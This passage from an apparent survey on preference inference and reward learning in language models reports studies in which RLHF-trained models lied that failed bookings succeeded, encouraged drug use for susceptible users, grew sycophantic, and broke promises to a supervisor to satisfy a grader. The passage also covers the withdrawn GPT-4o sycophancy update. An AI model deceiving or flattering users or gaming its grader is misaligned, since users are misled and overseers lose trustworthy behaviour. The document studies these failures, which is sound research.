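Assuming the judge saw everything is a modelling error, and correcting it helps. Where ambiguity remains, an exact posterior would include every return function that fits, so an assistant could see that it needs to ask about suppressed errors. Either method is hard to apply to real people because their beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about every state of a complex computer system.

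### Training on a thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models hid failures and also won approval in other ways. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they collected conversations rated thumbs up or down and trained the model to produce more of what users liked.

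In one task, the user wants to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, which is deceptive inflation in ordinary conversation. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

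In another task, users ask a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Some users reward encouragement, and the model learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on those tests.

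The booking and therapy tasks involve different modelling errors. A user who could see the booking error would stop rewarding the lie. The therapy user can already read the whole response, but approves of something that will harm them later. To infer what that user wants, an observer would need a likelihood model that separates momentary approval from lasting interests.

Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to reward manipulation, and they did not test with real users. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. For evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which RLHF led models to mislead human judges about factual and programming questions.

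### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, even when the users are wrong. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues demonstrated it in several commercial assistants in 2023. They also found, in existing human comparisons, that judges were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. This fits the theory of partial observation, because a judge who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when the model is wrong to agree.

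A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes the growth of agreement during preference training to bias in the comparisons. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and judges pick the agreeing response 62% of the time, which makes its score about 0.5 higher. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy agrees 40% of the time if λ is 0.5 and 97% of the time if λ is 0.1.

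The main rival explanation is that models learn to agree by imitating text, before anyone compares their responses. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, including pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training. The table gives the three models' average sycophancy score on each test.

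| Test | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest single increase after training on example answers was 11.7 points, in one model's agreement with opinions, and it came from a later stage of reinforcement learning that used checkable answers, not human preferences.

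Human judges may still be partly responsible despite these results. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models' preference data, the preferred responses activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question. When they tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions, every pretrained model did this and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. That can be good reasoning, since an expert's opinion is evidence.

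The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models usually kept their correct answers, and every model with further training gave them up more often. If the user named a wrong alternative, the further-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same claim came with the question, they followed it on only 12% to 52%. Several switched almost as often when they had been confident as when unsure. An observer weighing the user's claim as evidence would switch less often when confident.

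Even this second behaviour does not come only from human comparisons. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew with each stage of training. Imitation can explain much of the deference in pretrained models, but how readily a model gives in depends on how it is trained afterwards.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

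On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI already trained its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

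A small change in weights can change which answer wins. If a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on user feedback, the flattering answer wins once user feedback has more than 25% of the weight.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

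On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
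- let volunteers try some updates before release

The theory of partial observation would have predicted the direction of the change. A user can read every word of a reply without knowing whether their business plan is sound or how they will feel about the advice in a month. If those facts are part of the state, praise can look better than it is, and training on users' ratings will produce more of it. The theory also explains why the user test gave no warning, since the people in it had the same limited view as those whose ratings trained the model. Five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had warned specifically about training on thumbs-up ratings.

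But no one could have used the theory to predict that this update would cause the effect, or how large it would be, without knowing what users believed and how much weight each signal had. The incident is also a weak test of the theory, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the new signal.

### Siding with the grader

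A model may also learn to care about the scoring process itself. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Their method changes those beliefs and measures the effect. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the models have no behaviour to copy.

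Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
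|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version favored the grader much more strongly. Højmark and colleagues also gave the model beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader over users, leadership or European law. Its choices among those three changed much less.

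This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have unintended effects. Both sets lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

Reward-seeking is a different failure from the one in the CUDA example. In that example, the agent maximises the learned reward, as intended, but the reward is wrong because the judge's feedback was misinterpreted during training. A better likelihood model can help with that. A reward-seeking model, however, can emerge even if every training score is correct, because doing what the developer wants and doing what the grader rewards then earn the same score. More computing power or a better model of the judge would not separate the two aims. Errors in the scores make the problem worse, because a model that pursues the grader's approval then outscores one that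 does what the developer intended.

The developer now has a preference-inference problem too, because the model's behaviour in training fits two different goals. Højmark and colleagues tell the goals apart by creating a situation where each leads to a different action, much as advance orders could distinguish temptation from taste in the doughnut example.

Correcting the behaviour may be harder than detecting it. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that graders check for broken promises in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments by Schoen and others in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

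## Language models that infer a user's preferences in conversation

Training fits a chatbot to what people generally like, but it still has to infer what each user wants from what they say and choose. A language model does this by amortised inference, which means it learns a mapping from conversations to replies during training, then applies it to each new user without searching through possible preferences. AssistanceZero's network is similar, but it also outputs probabilities for the player's goal, whereas a chatbot normally outputs only its reply.

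### How a trained guess can replace a posterior

*Everything Is Prediction* sets out the theory. Suppose each text has some hidden property z, such as whether the traveller who wrote it cares about price. The best prediction of the next word is then:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over z of P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far)

The last factor is a posterior. Training rewards the model only for getting the left-hand side right, so the model never has to output the posterior. A perfect predictor would still behave like a Bayesian observer, but real language models only partly do so in tests. For example, changing the order of the examples in a prompt can change their predictions.

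The computation in a single pass through the network also grows only polynomially with the length of the text. So if P ≠ NP, a single pass will fail to find the most probable combination of goals in some of the cases the hardness theorem covers.

Amortised inference is likely to be biased towards the typical user. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* argues that training on word prediction pulls answers towards whatever is common, even when the input fully determines the right answer. Starting from the typical user is sensible, but the model must then give new evidence its full weight. Suppose 80% of travellers care more about price than speed, and a user twice picks the faster, more expensive flight. If each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers speed by e, as in the doughnut example, exact inference gives a 65% chance that she does. A model that gave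 each choice half its proper weight would put the chance at 40% and keep recommending cheap flights.

The model may also answer when it should ask a question. The value of asking depends on how uncertain the model is about the user's preferences, but a model that only produces replies can do so without estimating that uncertainty.

### Learning which flights someone likes

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with exact inference. Its simulated users choose flights by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. That makes 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences.

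Each conversation has five rounds:

1. The assistant sees three flights and recommends one.
2. The user tells the assistant which flight they prefer.
3. The researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, without telling it the answers.

There are only 624 reward functions, so a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The exact assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely, which matches how often they occur in the test. The table shows how often each assistant picked the right flight.

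| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores say little about what current models can do.

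Gemma still scored only 37% after 30 rounds, so slow learning alone doesn't explain its poor performance. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help much. It also had trouble using information it was given, and its recommendations were right only 38% of the time even when it received the exact assistant's conclusions about the user.

Gemma did worse the further a user's tastes were from its initial assumptions. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of models assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma scored about 60% on simulated users whose preferences matched what real people had stated.

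### What training on Bayesian guesses changes

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the user's favourite flight. In the other, it recommended the exact Bayesian assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The results for Gemma after five rounds were:

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Benchmark |
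|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (exact inference) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (exact inference) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |

The models had trained only on flights, so the other two rows measure transfer. Llama and Qwen showed much the same pattern, although Qwen's shopping scores with the two kinds of training were too close to tell apart. The shopping result matters most in practice, because shoppers can have too many possible preferences about real products for anyone to build an assistant that infers them exactly.

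Wrong Bayesian guesses teach better than right answers, probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet. That makes it a noisy guide to what the language model should conclude, whereas the Bayesian guess depends only on evidence the model can see. Mistakes alone don't help; Gemma reached only 45% when 40% of the correct answers were replaced with random errors.

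With real people, the trained models did better than the exact assistant. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. The exact assistant judges each reward function by whether it fits the choices, a modelling error that can make a careless choice count heavily against the true function. The trained models learned from an assistant with this flaw but were less affected by it. The trained Gemma also beat the exact assistant when simulated users chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time.

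In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate the trained Gemma models' beliefs. A probe is a simple statistical model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. They then fed the estimated beliefs into the exact assistant's decision rule.

| Gemma trained on | Own recommendations match the exact assistant | Recommendations from its recovered beliefs match |
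|---|---|---|
| Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations are therefore nearly the best possible given its beliefs, and most of its remaining error comes from those beliefs. The other model has useful information that it doesn't use in its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues also overwrote part of each model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular preference. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations usually changed when the exact rule required it, while the other model did little better than chance.

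Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a single pass has to serve every possible user, so it may only approximate the posterior. But they think more or better training could close the remaining gap.

### Answering too soon

Unlike the flight task, *PersonaChatBench* (2026) lets the assistant ask questions, and its simulated travellers reveal their preferences only as the conversation goes on. One wants the cheapest American Airlines flight from New York to Los Angeles that has one layover with lounge access. The assistant can't change a choice after recording it, yet GPT-5.5 recorded a flight in its first reply in 19 of 67 conversations. Eleven of those flights were wrong, and only three were the best available. Its first-reply choices earned 37% of the available credit, compared with 95% for later ones, so its main problem was choosing too early.

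Asking more questions is not enough to fix this. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation. An assistant earns 1 for identifying what the user meant, and loses some of that for every word it uses and for unhelpful questions. They then calculate:

normalised regret = (planner's score − model's score) / (planner's score − score for answering at once)

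The planner is a reference program that has access to the possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them. Regret is 0 for a model that matches the planner and 1 for a model that does no better than answering immediately.

On ambiguous factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret of the models tested, at 0.56, and identified the right meaning 84% of the time. K2-Think V2 was right 74% of the time, but it used so many words and questions that its regret was 8.75. In a product-search task, three other models had regrets between 0.99 and 2.01, so they would have done at least about as well by recommending a product immediately. All the users were simulated, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

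Models sometimes fail to ask even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so these rates overstate how well they can tell the difference. When given the questions to answer, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers.

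### Stereotypes from thin evidence

A user's age or nationality is weak evidence about what they want. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving models a demographic profile made five of seven models more accurate, but only by making their answers fit the group instead of the individual. On the paper's measure of this stereotyping, GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.0%. GPT-5.1 was also one of the most accurate models without a profile, so being good at the task did not prevent stereotyping. Real conversation history partly offset the effect.

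An exact Bayesian observer would also start from the group average, but would rely on it less as it learned about the individual. It would ignore group membership when that was irrelevant to the request. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that take speech as input don't reliably distinguish requests where group membership matters from those where it doesn't. Models that adapted more to a speaker's gender when asked to do so also tended to give more stereotyped answers when gender was irrelevant.

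### Using a language model as the likelihood

A language model can also do one part of the inference and leave the rest to Bayes' rule. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, model an observer watching a person and a robot work together to collect one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The person gives the robot one spoken instruction at the start. The observer then proceeds as follows:

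1. For each gem, plan what the pair would do to reach it.
2. Pick out the actions that the robot would need to know about, such as unlocking the blue door.
3. Use GPT-3 to estimate how probable the person's instruction would be, given those actions.
4. Multiply this by the prior and by the Boltzmann probability of each movement seen so far, then rescale so that the four results add up to one.

Suppose the person asks the robot to unlock the blue door, which leads to the yellow and blue gems. The red gem is behind a red door, and the person can reach the green gem without help. If GPT-3 gives the request a probability of 0.02 when the plan uses the blue door and 0.0004 when it uses the red one, the yellow and blue gems each get a posterior of just under 50% before anyone moves. The red gem gets about 1%, and the green gem gets almost nothing because the model assumes that people rarely give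 instructions when they don't need help.

Across 20 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated at 0.965 with people's average judgements. The correlation was 0.925 when neither the model nor the participants had the instruction. The test had only four goals. Ying and colleagues also chose the randomness of the pair's actions to fit the human data.

As with *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, the observer needs a plan for every goal. This is a drawback, although Ying and colleagues reduce the work by reusing earlier searches.

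*MMToM-QA* (2024) also replaces the planner. It gives a language model a hypothesized goal and belief, and records the probability the model assigns to the person's last action. This can be much faster than planning, but the number of hypotheses stays the same. At a thousand estimates a second, the billion or so combinations of thirty yes-or-no goals would take 12 days. The likelihood also depends on the language model's predictions of how people act, so if it predicts that everyone will act like the typical person, even exact inference will carry that error into the posterior.

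In a simpler hybrid, the language model estimates the user's preferences and an ordinary program makes the choice. Qiu and colleagues had models give probabilities for the user's attitude to each flight feature, then applied the exact assistant's decision rule to them. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 51% to 57% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 42% to 50%. *Value of Information* (2026) uses similar estimates on the flight task to decide when a question is worth asking.

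### Whether larger models have closed the gap

To show that a larger model matches exact inference, researchers would need a task where they can compute the exact posterior. The model's accuracy would have to rise as quickly as the exact assistant's, for unusual users as well as typical ones. The model would also have to reach the same conclusion whatever order the choices came in, and ask a question whenever the posterior made one worthwhile. A high average score would not be enough, since Gemma scored about 60% on users with common tastes while learning almost nothing about them.

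In the flight task, Llama 3 70B gained 13 percentage points over five rounds, while the 8B version gained 2. Size helped, but the larger model still finished 23 points behind exact inference. Qiu and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before answering.

The most encouraging result comes from Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between 13 more pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the later choices as follows:

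| What the model knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| The first 13 choices | 74% |

A standard economic model, which uses the Boltzmann formula and was fitted separately to each person's first 13 choices, was right 75% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results. So in this narrow setting, a language model can learn from a few choices about as well as an explicit model. But the economic model keeps only a point estimate, and nobody knows how well an ideal observer would have done with people who are sometimes inconsistent.

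The evidence on asking questions is mixed. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that larger models handled ambiguous conversations better than smaller ones. But in the shopping task of *Beyond expert users* (2026), larger models tended to stop talking to the user too early. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, while smaller models typically used all five.

*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on a more realistic task. Its 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, must infer unstated preferences from records of real people's daily lives. The results can show which model infers preferences best, but not how far that model is from ideal inference, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for a real person's life.
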